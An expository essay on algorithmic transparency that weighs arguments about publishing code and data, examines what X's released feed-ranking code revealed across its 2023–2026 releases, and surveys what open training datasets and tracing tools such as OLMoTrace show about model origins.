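The premise about weights holds only for some models. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* describes an expert trying to find out why ChatGPT gave a wrong answer. The expert could find mistakes in the code but could not interpret the weights or the billions of calculations that use them. Researchers have since found ways to recover some of what weights encode, but nobody can read a large network like a page of rules. Many systems that make decisions about people are much simpler, however. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public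 Reason* points out that many use models such as decision trees. A person can follow a small decision tree from one question to the next until it reaches an answer.

Training data don't come with reasons, and having the data isn't enough to know what training will produce. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses Anders Søgaard's term "training opacity" for cases in which experts can't say how the data led to the weights. Small changes to the data, or to the order in which the model receives the examples, can lead to different weights. But data do answer some questions about origins. In a 2016 article for the London School of Economics, Frank Pasquale wrote that however complex a credit score is, he would still want to know whether health records went into it, and that a list of the sources is not too complicated for a person to understand.

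The premise that publication captures only a snapshot of a system is strongest for systems that learn from every decision, because the published rule is out of date almost at once. It is weakest for a downloaded model.

Few people would deny that most of the public can't read code or weights. Kroll and colleagues add that even someone who checks her own case can't discover whether a system discriminates, because that requires comparing many people's cases. But the premise concerns only what citizens can learn by reading the material themselves, so it doesn't show that the public would learn nothing from the few who can read it and compare the cases.

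The strong conclusion would not follow even if every premise were true without exception. The first three premises concern what a reader can't learn from one kind of material, but a reader may have several kinds. At the village bank, a person with both the code and the number 18 can predict every decision, though neither is enough alone. With a large model, the code and weights together make a working copy, and a person who has one can ask it questions that the company might refuse to answer. She won't understand every step, but she will learn more about how the model behaves.

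The weak conclusion still holds. The premise about data is nearly enough by itself if the aim is to understand a model's origins. If the aim is to understand its behaviour or mechanism, the answer depends on the model and the reader. A small decision tree may need only a short explanation, but understanding a large network takes research.

### What advocates of disclosure claimed

The weak conclusion is an important criticism only if somebody believed the opposite. Kroll and colleagues write that advocates of transparency "often claim" that an analyst can work out how a program behaves by reviewing its source code. The only work they cite for this is Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015). But in that book Pasquale calls transparency "an interim step on the road to intelligibility" and says that it is not enough, particularly in finance. Banks have responded to disclosure rules by making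 transactions more complicated, and a firm can answer a request for information with 30 million pages. Pasquale argues that regulators should go well beyond requiring publication and limit complexity itself, and that a transaction too complex to explain to outsiders may be too complex to allow.

Pasquale (2010) had also argued, in *Beyond Innovation and Competition*, that many secrets should go to a regulator and not to the public, an approach he called "qualified transparency". One of his cases was 2bigfeet.com, a shop for large shoes that dropped off the first page of Google's results in November 2003, just before the Christmas season. The owner contacted Google several times and said he never got a response. Google suggested that he might have hired someone who broke its rules for improving a site's ranking, but wouldn't say which rules. If Google published its whole method, spammers could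 use it to push their own sites up the rankings. Pasquale therefore proposed an expert body that would see the method in confidence and help courts and agencies judge complaints. By the end of the 2015 book, he wanted independent reviewers to be able to understand important decisions soon, and the decisions to become part of a public record over the following decades.

Pasquale's critics have a point, because in 2015 he thought that technology companies' methods were hard to understand mainly because of secrecy and scale, and he defined opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility". If secrecy is most of the problem, disclosure would solve most of it, which leaves little room for the mismatch Burrell described between learned models and human reasoning, since that remains after publication. *The Human Condition and The Black Box Society*, a review of his book in boundary 2, acknowledges that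 Pasquale does not treat transparency as an end in itself, but says he still relies on it to some extent as an ideal.

Pasquale took up the problem of complexity in the 2016 article. The head of the lending company Affirm, asked about a particular loan, had said "I wouldn't know" and explained that the mathematical model had approved the borrower. Pasquale replied that people can control a process without understanding it. They can inspect the data that go in, restrict where companies may use such models, and forbid results that unfairly disadvantage certain groups. A government could also deny some licences or privileges to a bank that can't explain its decisions to its customers. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks complex systems can't be regulated, but in giving it Pasquale concedes that people may still not understand how a system works after disclosure.

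Some writers still rely on the chain of reasoning that Ananny and Crawford attacked. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that disclosure makes automated systems explainable and therefore accountable, but it means disclosure of "the proxies and procedures used in decision-making". A bank that says it uses income to predict whether people will repay has explained something, unlike a bank that only posts its code. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) defines transparency as making a system's inner workings understandable to the people it concerns. Under that definition, a company that publishes a file nobody can follow hasn't achieved transparency, so the critics' complaint is about disclosure rather than transparency.

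Policymakers have adopted something like the weak conclusion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls transparency necessary for accountability but often insufficient without ways to verify what companies disclose. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) applies the critique to laws that require developers to publish information about training data, such as California's AB 2013 and the European Union's AI Act. It still credits earlier work on documenting data with making data transparency central to accountability.

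### Understanding a system through its purpose

Joshua Kroll, lead author of *Accountable Algorithms*, later argued in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that it is a category error to call some software impossible to understand. In his view, this treats a tool as a mystery and leaves out the people who chose to use it. Somebody built the system for a purpose and decided it was good enough. Others can ask what the purpose was, which alternatives the designers rejected, and how they know the system works.

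He borrows two terms from logic. An *intensional* definition of a collection gives a rule for membership, such as "even numbers between 1 and 9", and an *extensional* one lists the members: 2, 4, 6 and 8. Similarly, people can understand software intensionally, through its goals and design, or extensionally, by measuring what goes in and what comes out. Suppose a credit model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay. A reviewer can reject the model without tracing its arithmetic, because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. Measurement can reveal problems that the design doesn't. The news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with what happened afterwards and found that the system wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

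Kroll goes further on disclosure than the 2017 article. He cites it for the claim that disclosing code or data is neither necessary nor sufficient "for improving understanding of a system". This claim is hard to reconcile with what he and his colleagues had written about reading code, which can show what data a program takes in and where it treats inputs differently. Learning those things improves a person's understanding, even if much remains unclear. Kroll does accept in the same passage that disclosure serves transparency, and notes that openness only helps if enough people examine the code.

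Kroll's argument works best for software with a definite job. If a bank wants a model to predict who will repay a loan, a reviewer can compare the predictions with the repayments. The argument fits a general-purpose chatbot less well, because its makers don't know in advance everything people will ask it to do. Kroll admits that some developers apply learning methods to data without thinking about what the result is for. He calls that malpractice, which may be fair, but condemning the practice doesn't make the resulting systems easier to understand. Even someone who knows what a model is for and how often it errs may be unable to say what it would do with a new input, or which steps would produce the answer.

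Kroll wants to know who set a system's requirements, why they preferred one design to another, and how they tested the result, so he is not arguing for publishing less. He says this information almost always exists, but the people who need it for a review generally can't get it.

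## Source code: what X's published ranking code shows and leaves out

X, formerly Twitter, has published the code behind its main feed, "For You", several times, which makes the feed a good real-world test of what the public can learn from source code. The feed mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised that the first release, in March 2023, would let any interested person "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users", in a post quoted in Bekavac and Mayer's (2026) audit of the code.

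People can try to predict what a program will do by reading its code (static review) or by running it on chosen inputs. Both methods have the general limits that Kroll and colleagues described, including the theorem that no checker works on every program. People studying a feed's code run into more ordinary problems first. For example, one line of X's 2025 code multiplies the score of a stranger's post by a setting that defaults to 0.75, which lowers the score by a quarter. X can override the default while the program runs, and a value of 1 would leave the score unchanged, so readers can't tell from the code whether X lowers these scores in practice.

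Testing is no easier, because a post's place in the feed depends on who is looking, what that person did before and which other posts could be shown. It also depends on the trained model X uses, which outsiders don't have.

### The 2023 release and its formula

The first release, on March 31, 2023, showed how Twitter assembled the feed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the steps. Each time a user opened the feed, the system gathered about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed, and a simple model reduced that number. A neural network then took in several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post, and predicted how likely the user was to like, repost or reply to the post, among other actions. The program multiplied each probability by a number, added up the results and ranked the posts by their totals.

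Engineers call these multipliers weights, but people at the company chose them, so they are configuration values and not model weights. "Reaction weights" is a clearer name. In 2023 they included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose the network predicts the following about two posts for one user:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
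| Post A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Score of A = (0.20 × 0.5) + (0.05 × 1) + (0.01 × 13.5) = 0.285

Score of B = (0.05 × 0.5) + (0.01 × 1) + (0.03 × 13.5) = 0.440

B ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like A and five times as likely to repost it. More than 90% of B's score comes from a 3% chance of a reply. If X cut only the reply weight, to the value of 5 it published in August 2026, A would rank first, with a score of 0.200 to B's 0.185. The order flips at a reply weight of 5.75. This is only an illustration, since it holds the other reaction weights fixed and uses invented probabilities. The real probabilities come from the model, which outsiders don't have.

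Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the formula wasn't in the code. Twitter adjusted the reaction weights often, so it stored them separately and had to publish them separately. It had already updated the public file once when Narayanan wrote. He still considered the formula the most important thing Twitter revealed, because no major platform had published one before. The formula suggested that Twitter wasn't rewarding posts for making people pause as they scrolled. It also gave a large weight to the chance that a user would click "not interested", so people could improve their feeds by clicking it.

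Twitter withheld its trained models and its data on users' behavior, which Narayanan thought it couldn't release without violating their privacy. It also withheld the code for training models to detect most kinds of rule-breaking posts, for fear that people would use it to game the system. As a result, outsiders couldn't run the feed to find out why a particular user had seen a particular post. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, likewise found that the release included code but that key parameters, input features and model weights were missing or abstracted. Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest' and akin to misinformation*, reported a harsher complaint from some critics, who said nobody could understand the code without the missing data. "Dishonest" is too strong for a release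 that included a formula no rival had published, but the release couldn't provide the prediction Musk had promised.

The code was more useful for finding rules people had written by hand, which readers could understand without the trained model. The code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for other users. Twitter had advertised that it prioritised subscribers' replies, but its subscription page didn't mention a boost for their ordinary posts. Jonathan Stray, a researcher on recommender systems, observed that if the boost counted as paid promotion, the Federal Trade Commission might require Twitter to label those posts as advertisements.

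Multiplying subscribers' scores by two to four could less than double their reach or more than quadruple it, depending on the user and the post. Narayanan explains that a score has no meaning outside the ranking. Suppose a subscriber's post scores 0.100 and competes with posts scoring 0.285 and 0.440. Doubling its score to 0.200 leaves it in last place, but if it had started at 0.230, doubling would give it 0.460 and move it from last place to first. The effect also builds up over time, because people react to the posts they see and the system learns from their reactions. Only Twitter could measure the actual gain, by showing some users the feed with the boost and others the feed without it.

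### Tracing posts backwards through the 2025 release

Musk said in March 2023 that Twitter would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. The public code received only two substantial updates over the next two and a half years, in July 2023 and September 2025. The second added 65,319 lines in a single batch and brought Grok, the company's language model, into the ranking and moderation of posts.

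Luka Bekavac and Simon Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen, published their audit of the September 2025 code in November 2026. They cite a review of 176 audits of online platforms' algorithms that found only one, an audit of news apps, in which researchers had inspected source code directly. X's release has about 615,000 lines, so they read it selectively. They listed the components that X described as active or new, then started where the program assembles the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data that produced it. They set aside any code that the current feed never calls, and recorded each place where the code relied on something missing from the release. They used language models to help find definitions and trace references, and checked every claim about the code themselves.

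They sorted the components into four classes:

- *Fully inspectable*: the release contains both the logic and its settings. One example is a rule that drops posts more than 48 hours old.
- *Parameter-dependent*: the logic is visible, but X sets the values elsewhere, as with the 0.75 for strangers' posts.
- *Interface only*: the code calls an outside service or model and receives an answer. A reader can see that Grok labels posts, for example, but not how.
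- *Opaque*: the code gives only a name, such as that of an internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra ways into the feed.

To show how the classes combine, Bekavac and Mayer trace a paying subscriber's reply on its way to someone who doesn't follow its author. Readers can fully inspect the 48-hour rule, but the release leaves out the service that supplies the author's subscription status and the model that predicts 15 kinds of reaction. After that, two visible factors of 0.75, one for strangers' posts and one for replies, reduce the score to 0.5625 of its original value, unless X has changed them. A reader can reconstruct the route in some detail but can't tell whether the reply will reach anyone.

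The audit found 13 dead ends, meaning models, services, lists and settings that active code needs but the release doesn't contain. They include the two models that can rank posts, the instructions Grok follows when it labels a post as spam or low quality, and the real values of the 30 reaction weights. All 30 weights default to zero in the published code, so posts A and B would both score 0 with those defaults. Most of the weights can be set anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000. The code therefore shows which reactions X could reward, but not which ones it does.

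The audit also found 36 references to settings that don't exist in the 2025 release. All of them are in code left over from 2023 that the current feed no longer uses. They include the old ranker's reaction weights and a rule that let subscribers' posts reach strangers more easily. A reader who didn't check which code was in use could wrongly conclude that X still favours subscribers in this way. The explicit subscriber boosts from 2023 are also gone. Subscription status is now one of the ranking model's inputs. It may raise or lower a post's score, but outsiders can't see by how much.

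A feature that appears in published code may have no effect on the feed. The 2025 code can label posts as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, but a programmer wrote in a comment next to the label that it doesn't affect recommendations. The audit found no filter or ranking step in the released code that uses the label, which supports the comment. However, if X turns on logging, the system can record how many posts of each kind a user receives, along with the user's ID. The release doesn't show whether X has turned logging on or what X does with the logs.

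Bekavac and Mayer conclude that the release shows investigators where to look. For each question the code leaves open, they list the missing item that would answer it, and they suggest that researchers request these items under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Nobody could have drawn up this useful list without the code, but it is much less than Musk promised.

### The three releases of 2026

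In January 2026 X published the code for a rewritten system in a new public repository. According to the repository's introduction, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), a model based on Grok now ranks everything in the feed. The model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) called the release complete and quoted Musk's pledge to publish new code every four weeks with notes on what had changed.

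Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* reported that X now disclosed less about how it weighted different reactions than it had in 2023. The computer scientist John Thickstun told Engadget that X was moving decisions into neural networks that even its own engineers might not understand. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann also called the new code less transparent than one might assume. Readers could find the 2023 boost for subscribers because engineers had written it into the code, but reading the code wouldn't reveal a similar preference that a model had learned.

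The next major update came on May 15, more than sixteen weeks later. xAI's notes list a program that runs the ranking process from start to finish, along with new components for interpreting posts, handling advertisements and finding posts to rank. Aras, in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, read this version and found that the system inserts items into the feed after ranking posts by score, which the scoring formula alone doesn't show.

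X published far more of its code on August 13. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the public code grew to between 10 and 15 times its earlier size. It now included filters for rule-breaking posts and the numbers that weight different reactions. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders could run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that X released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse it.

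Unlike the 2025 code, the release showed which reactions X rewards. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the new formula, describes about sixty predictions, each with its own weight. They include whether a user will like a post, reply to it, copy its link or block its author, and how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. In 2023 Narayanan had welcomed the apparent absence of predictions about viewing time.

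*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, has the most detailed list of what X still withheld. According to the guide, X published the design of its ranking model, Phoenix, but not the trained weights that the live service uses. X also withheld the prompts for Grox, the component that interprets posts, along with some rule files and the code that builds each user's action history. In several places, X had replaced the real severity cutoff for violations with 9.99. Someone who runs the ranker themselves will therefore get different predictions from X's.

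| What an investigator would want | September 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction weights | All set to zero | Published |
| Design of the ranking model | Withheld | Published |
| Trained numbers of the live ranking model | Withheld | Withheld |
| Prompts for interpreting posts | Withheld | Withheld |
| Rules that limit a post's visibility | Names of labels, without what triggers them | Published in part, with several cutoffs blanked out |

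The comparison is rough because X rewrote the system between the two releases, so some of the 13 dead ends may concern parts it no longer uses. Among the gaps that clearly still applied, the August release closed the one about reaction weights and narrowed those about the ranking model and the visibility rules, but it did not include the prompts.

In a statement quoted in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026), X said it wanted people to find out for themselves whether a platform was limiting their reach. (Users call it "shadowbanning" when a platform does this without telling them.) The published code doesn't record what happened to anyone's posts, so X also added a settings page called "Under the Hood", where users can download a file that shows whether X has put labels on their account or posts. The file is available only to people who have posted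 at least ten times in the past month, which excludes those who mostly read and seldom post. For someone who wants to contest a decision, it is probably more useful than the rest of the release, although it comes from the company they are complaining about.

### Whether X runs the code it publishes

Everything outsiders learn from the code depends on X using it. Several Slashdot readers raised this doubt as soon as the August release came out. One expected the public code to be broadly genuine but thought it would leave out the "levers" that people can pull while the system is running. Kroll and colleagues had pointed out in 2017 that outsiders can't confirm that an organisation runs the code it discloses. Bekavac and Mayer's check for unused code doesn't solve this problem, because it shows which parts of the release connect to the feed as the release defines it, and X may deploy something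 else.

Outsiders can't check whether X runs its published code by running that code on a user's data and comparing the result with the user's feed. They lack the live model and the full user data, so any difference might come from those missing parts. Someone with access to X's servers could run a better test, for example by computing a SHA-256 hash of the program there and comparing it with the hash of a program built from the public code. A match wouldn't show what settings X uses, so a thorough inspector would also have to check those, more than once.

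In July 2026 Musk promised to open all of X's code and invite independent third parties to confirm that the live system matched it. On July 25 the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *马斯克推动X全面开源* (2026) that X had not named any auditors or explained how they would work. Pensler reports that some academics, whom X did not name, saw the ranking code before its release in August. Reading the code would not have let them confirm that X's servers were running it.

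Publishing code at least puts a company on record. If X says that its reply weight is 5 and an employee or a court later shows that it was 20, people can catch X in a specific falsehood. That would be harder if X had published nothing, but it still requires someone with access to X's internal systems.

### Advice drawn from the code

Many of the people who read X's code want to know how to get more attention. On the day of the August release, Malk posted a thread, *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, offering to explain the algorithm so that anyone could understand it. Malk told readers that sharing a link "is worth 40x a like" and that a single report could destroy a post. The first claim also made the news, in Antipov's (2026) *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like").

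X's code gives a like a weight of 0.5 and copying a post's link a weight of 20, which is the forty-to-one ratio in the headline. But the program multiplies each weight by the chance that a particular user will react that way, and few people copy links. If a hypothetical user has a 20% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the possible like adds 0.10 to the score and the possible copy adds 0.02, so the like contributes five times as much. When somebody actually copies a link, it affects scores only indirectly, by changing what the model predicts about other users, and doesn't add 20 points to the post.

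The warning about reports is wrong for the same reason. The formula applies a large penalty based on the predicted chance that this user will report the post, not on actual reports by other people. An actual report might still harm a post, through the model's later predictions or a moderator's decision, but the penalty in the formula doesn't show that one report is enough to do so.

Advice to particular trades has the same weakness. Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, drew lessons for musicians about video, conversations in the replies and links to other sites. This advice may work, but the code can't show that it does, because the benefit depends on what the live model predicts about each musician's audience. *What's missing* is more careful. It endorses only tactics that X's published list supports, and leaves out claims such as "post at 9am".

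These readers had the correct number, but most of them misunderstood what it did. Their mistakes show that a published setting can mislead readers who don't know what the program multiplies it by. This doesn't prove that the public as a whole would misread the code, since people who sell advice have a reason to exaggerate.

### What scholars learned with the code and without it

Li and Gao's September 2026 study is the best example so far of research that needed the code. They examined whether X's scoring rule helps misinformation spread. Watching the feed alone isn't enough to find out, because it doesn't show how the same posts would spread under a different rule. So they rebuilt the 2023 system from the published code, fitted it to a collection of posts about the 2024 American election, and simulated how posts would spread under several rules. They couldn't check the truth of every post,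 so they counted a post as low-credibility if it linked to an unreliable source.

Li and Gao traced the advantage of less credible posts to the way the program adds up likes, reposts and replies, which lets many expected likes make up for few expected replies. They regard a like or a repost as a quick reaction and a reply as a more thoughtful one, because the user has to read the post and compose an answer. The addition favours less credible posts because they draw a smaller share of replies. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the reactions to an average low-credibility post and 46.4% of the reactions to a high-credibility one.

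In the simulation, changing the reaction weights did little to reduce this advantage and sometimes increased it. A rule that scaled down a post's score unless the model predicted enough thoughtful reactions worked better. Suppose such a rule halved the score of any post with less than a 2% chance of a reply. With the reply weight at 5, post A's score would fall from 0.200 to 0.100, and post B, at 0.185, would rank first again. Li and Gao found that their version of the rule shifted attention away from low-credibility posts without reducing overall engagement, and the main result held up in 46 further checks.

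Li and Gao's simulation shows that the published rule can help misinformation under realistic conditions. This finding improves public understanding of the ranking, and it may outlast a particular set of weights because X's 2026 system still adds up reactions. But Li and Gao didn't have the production logs, and they assumed that a formula published in 2023 still described the feed in 2024, although Narayanan had warned that platforms change their weights frequently. How much the rule helped misinformation on X itself is still unknown.

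In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, published in August 2026, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined whether the feed promotes what its users care about, without access to X's systems. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American X users, chosen to match the country in ethnicity, gender and party. Each person filled in a survey on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A browser extension collected the posts in their For You feed and all recent posts from accounts they followed. A language model that the team had trained on human judgments then identified the values each post expressed. By comparing the two sets of posts, the team could tell which values made a followed account's post more likely to appear in For You.

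The results are rank correlations, which compare two orderings of the same 19 values, such as by their importance to a person and by how strongly the feed promotes them. A correlation of 1 means the orders match, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 means they are unrelated. Between people's own values and the posts of accounts they followed, the average was 0.302, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. Between their values and what the feed promoted, it was −0.150 overall, −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. When the team repeated the study, the figures were −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The mismatch for Democrats therefore seems reliable but modest, while for Republicans there may be none.

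Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies were less consistent, and for Democrats the correlation between replying and fit was slightly negative (−0.070). If people reply to posts that annoy them and the system counts replies heavily, it will show them more of those posts. The team had to take the weight of a reply from Twitter's 2023 release, which set it at 27 times that of a like. They say the explanation still needs a causal test. The evidence about replies is also thin, because it comes from 961 reactions by 149 people. If replies made up 6.8% of those, as they did of reactions in general, there were only about 65 of them.

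In the paper, people mainly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. This doesn't support the claim in the university's own summary, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

The two studies also interpret replies differently. Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of thought, and their rule would promote posts that attract replies. Epstein and colleagues think a reply is often a sign of irritation, in which case the same rule might fill the feed with provocations. Both could be partly right, because a long answer and an insult are both replies, and the formula gives them the same weight. Researchers can find that weight in X's code, but they have to study users to learn why people reply.

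Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in response to the August study that the company had since changed its algorithm and cut recommendations of such "ragebait" to about a tenth, as IT之家 reported in *斯坦福大学研究* (2026). The published code gives replies a lower weight than in 2023, which fits the claim, but it doesn't show how many infuriating posts users now see. Repeating the study with the browser extension would test the claim better and wouldn't require X to publish anything.

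## Training data: what it shows of a model's origins

None of X's releases included the user data its ranking model learned from, so outsiders can see how the feed adds up the model's predictions but can't trace those predictions to what users did. Some makers of language and image models have published their training data in full, while others publish only a summary, and people call both practices "data transparency".

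*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* distinguishes describing a dataset from giving access to it. A description covers details such as the data's size, its sources and whether it includes personal information. Access can mean the whole dataset, a sample of it, or only *membership* queries, in which someone submits a document and learns whether the dataset contains it. Suppose the village bank, which set its cutoff of 18 from the incomes of four past borrowers, announces that it trained on "local lending records, including personal information". A villager who once defaulted can't tell from this whether her record was one of the four. A membership query would tell her, and with all four records she could work out how her default had affected the cutoff. According to the paper, no policy required developers to answer membership queries as of January 2026.

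Even with full access, nobody could read all of a large dataset. Reading a trillion tokens, or about 750 billion words, would take some 5,700 years at 250 words a minute without pause. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 32B, a fully open language model, on 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. People can search all of that text by computer in seconds, but they have to decide what to search for.

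### What people found in three open datasets

The Washington Post (2023) examined the dataset C4 to find out which websites chatbots learn from. Google made C4 by filtering an April 2019 scrape of the web and used it to train T5. Meta also used it to train its first Llama model. Google didn't offer C4 for download, but researchers at the Allen Institute had rebuilt it. In Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*, two of the journalists recall that they first planned to sort the 1,000 largest sites by hand, but then noticed that these held only 8% of the tokens. They then got the full list of 15.7 million domains, merged duplicates such as mobile versions, and used an analytics firm's labels to sort about 10 million sites into categories. Many of the rest had disappeared from the web.

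The three largest sources in C4 were Google's patent site, Wikipedia and the subscription library Scribd. Copies of the Colorado and Florida voter registers ranked 40th and 73rd. B-ok.org, a market for pirated e-books, ranked 190th, and the data included at least 27 other sites that the American government had identified as markets for piracy and counterfeits. The Post also let readers look up any site. The programmer Simon Willison found that his blog ranked 106,649th, with 189,767 tokens (Willison 2023). He could learn from this that his writing was in C4, but not how much those tokens, 0.0001% of the total, affected any model.

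The Post's word counts are harder to interpret than its list of sites. It found more than 200 million copyright symbols and treated them as marks of registered works. But copyright begins when somebody creates a work, with or without the symbol, so the count doesn't show how much of C4 is protected. The Post also found over 72,000 instances of "swastika", which was on the list of banned terms Google used to filter the data. A search for that word will find histories of Nazi Germany and pages about Hindu temples as well as propaganda, and somebody has to read the pages to tell them apart.

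Some training text has no label to show where it came from. Books3, part of a public collection called the Pile, consisted of very long lines, each containing the full text of a book with no title or author label. *Revealed*, Reisner's (2023) article in The Atlantic, describes how he identified the books by writing one program to extract their ISBNs and another to look these up in an online database. From roughly 190,000 entries, he identified more than 170,000 books, most published in the previous 20 years and many pirated. They included at least nine by Haruki Murakami and 102 pulp novels by L. Ron Hubbard.

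Developers' statements, rather than the text of the books, showed who had trained on them. Meta named its data sources in its first Llama report, a practice it later dropped, and Bloomberg confirmed to Reisner that its language model had used Books3. In Literary Hub's *Alex Reisner on Covering Books3 and Fighting Piracy*, he explains that authors who don't find their books in the database can't assume their work hasn't been used, since companies also train on datasets that nobody outside can search.

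The German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web. Developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the list and found links to images of child sexual abuse. People had suspected that it contained some, but the law doesn't allow them to search for such images.

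In Hendrix's 2023 interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel explained how he had searched without viewing the images. Microsoft's PhotoDNA service can fetch a picture and compare its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. By default it handled only about five requests a second, so checking the whole list would have taken 37 years. Thiel therefore started with the images LAION's own software had rated most likely to be explicit. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked any matches. Thiel then used numerical descriptions of the confirmed images to find similar ones in the dataset, and ran those through PhotoDNA and a second detector.

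The search confirmed 1,008 links to images of abuse or likely abuse, and Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had detected. About 30% of the links he checked were already dead, so earlier models may have trained on images that nobody can now find.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once. It compared the images' fingerprints with more than 16 million supplied by child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008 (LAION 2024). LAION calls this an upper limit and says it refutes much larger estimates. But it used exact fingerprints, which, as Thiel had pointed out, don't match if an image has been changed at all. The figure is therefore an upper limit only for exact copies of images already on the lists, and it doesn't rule out Thiel's guess.

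Thiel told Hendrix that he could do this analysis only because the developers had been open about their training material, and that he suspected closed models had the same problem to varying degrees. He also thought the dataset's many explicit images of adults and ordinary images of children had contributed to what the models could produce, because image models are good at combining concepts. If so, a model might be able to generate abuse images without having trained on any, and finding such images in the dataset doesn't show how much they contributed.

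### Matching an answer to the data

For a language model, the simplest way to look for the origin of an answer is to search the training data for the same words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's open models while the user waits. It works in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that also appears word for word in the training data, making each stretch as long as possible without running past the end of a sentence or line.
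2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer. The program multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps those with the lowest results. Two tokens that each make up a twentieth of all text score 1 in 400, while two that each occur once in 100,000 tokens score 1 in 10 billion.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
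4. Merge stretches that overlap, and combine extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their words fit the whole question and answer, and highlight the best matches most brightly.

The tool is fast because it uses a prebuilt index that sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. This lets a program find a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. Tracing answers that averaged 458 tokens through all 4.6 trillion tokens of data took about 4.5 seconds each.

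When the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", for example, OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data, and a user could open one of the matching documents to see which website it came from. Other matches are less helpful. In an early test, an expert graded the documents for relevance from 0 to 3, and the top-ranked document scored 1.90 on average.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the answer, or as evidence that the answer is true. The village bank shows why a match doesn't prove a cause. The bank refuses an applicant with an income of 10, and a search of its records finds a defaulter who also earned 10. But if the bank deletes that record and retrains, the highest income among defaulters is still 14, so the cutoff stays at 18 and the applicant is still refused. Similarly, many web pages mention when the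 Space Needle opened, and a model would probably give the same date without the ten that OLMoTrace showed.

A document can also influence an answer without matching it word for word. The model may have paraphrased it, or learned a fact from a text in another language. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks an exact match. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method on a measure of how high each ranked the true source.

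### Estimating which examples mattered

A direct way to test what a training example caused is to remove it, train the model again and see what changes. Suppose the village bank removes the record of the defaulter who earned 14. The cutoff falls to (10 + 22) ÷ 2 = 16, and an applicant earning 17, whom the bank had refused because of that record, gets a loan.

Nobody could retrain a large language model once for each of 3.2 billion documents. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains the usual shortcut, which estimates the effect of removing an example from the effect of a tiny change in how much it counts. Give each example a multiplier m, equal to 1 in normal training and 0 if training leaves the example out. Let f be the output of interest, such as the bank's cutoff or the probability that a chatbot gives a certain answer. Then

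influence of example i = ∂f/∂mᵢ, with every multiplier at 1

f without example i ≈ f with all examples − influence of example i

The other programmer's rule for the village bank shows how accurate the estimate is. The rule puts the cutoff at 19, halfway between the defaulters' mean income (12) and the repayers' (26). If the defaulter who earned 14 has the multiplier m, the defaulters' mean is (10 + 14m) ÷ (1 + m). Near m = 1, this mean changes by 1 for each unit of m, so the cutoff changes by 0.5, and the formula gives a cutoff of 18.5 without that borrower. Retraining without that borrower gives (10 + 26) ÷ 2 = 18. The estimated change is in the right direction but only half the true size. With 1,000 defaulters instead of two, it would be within 0.1% of the true change.

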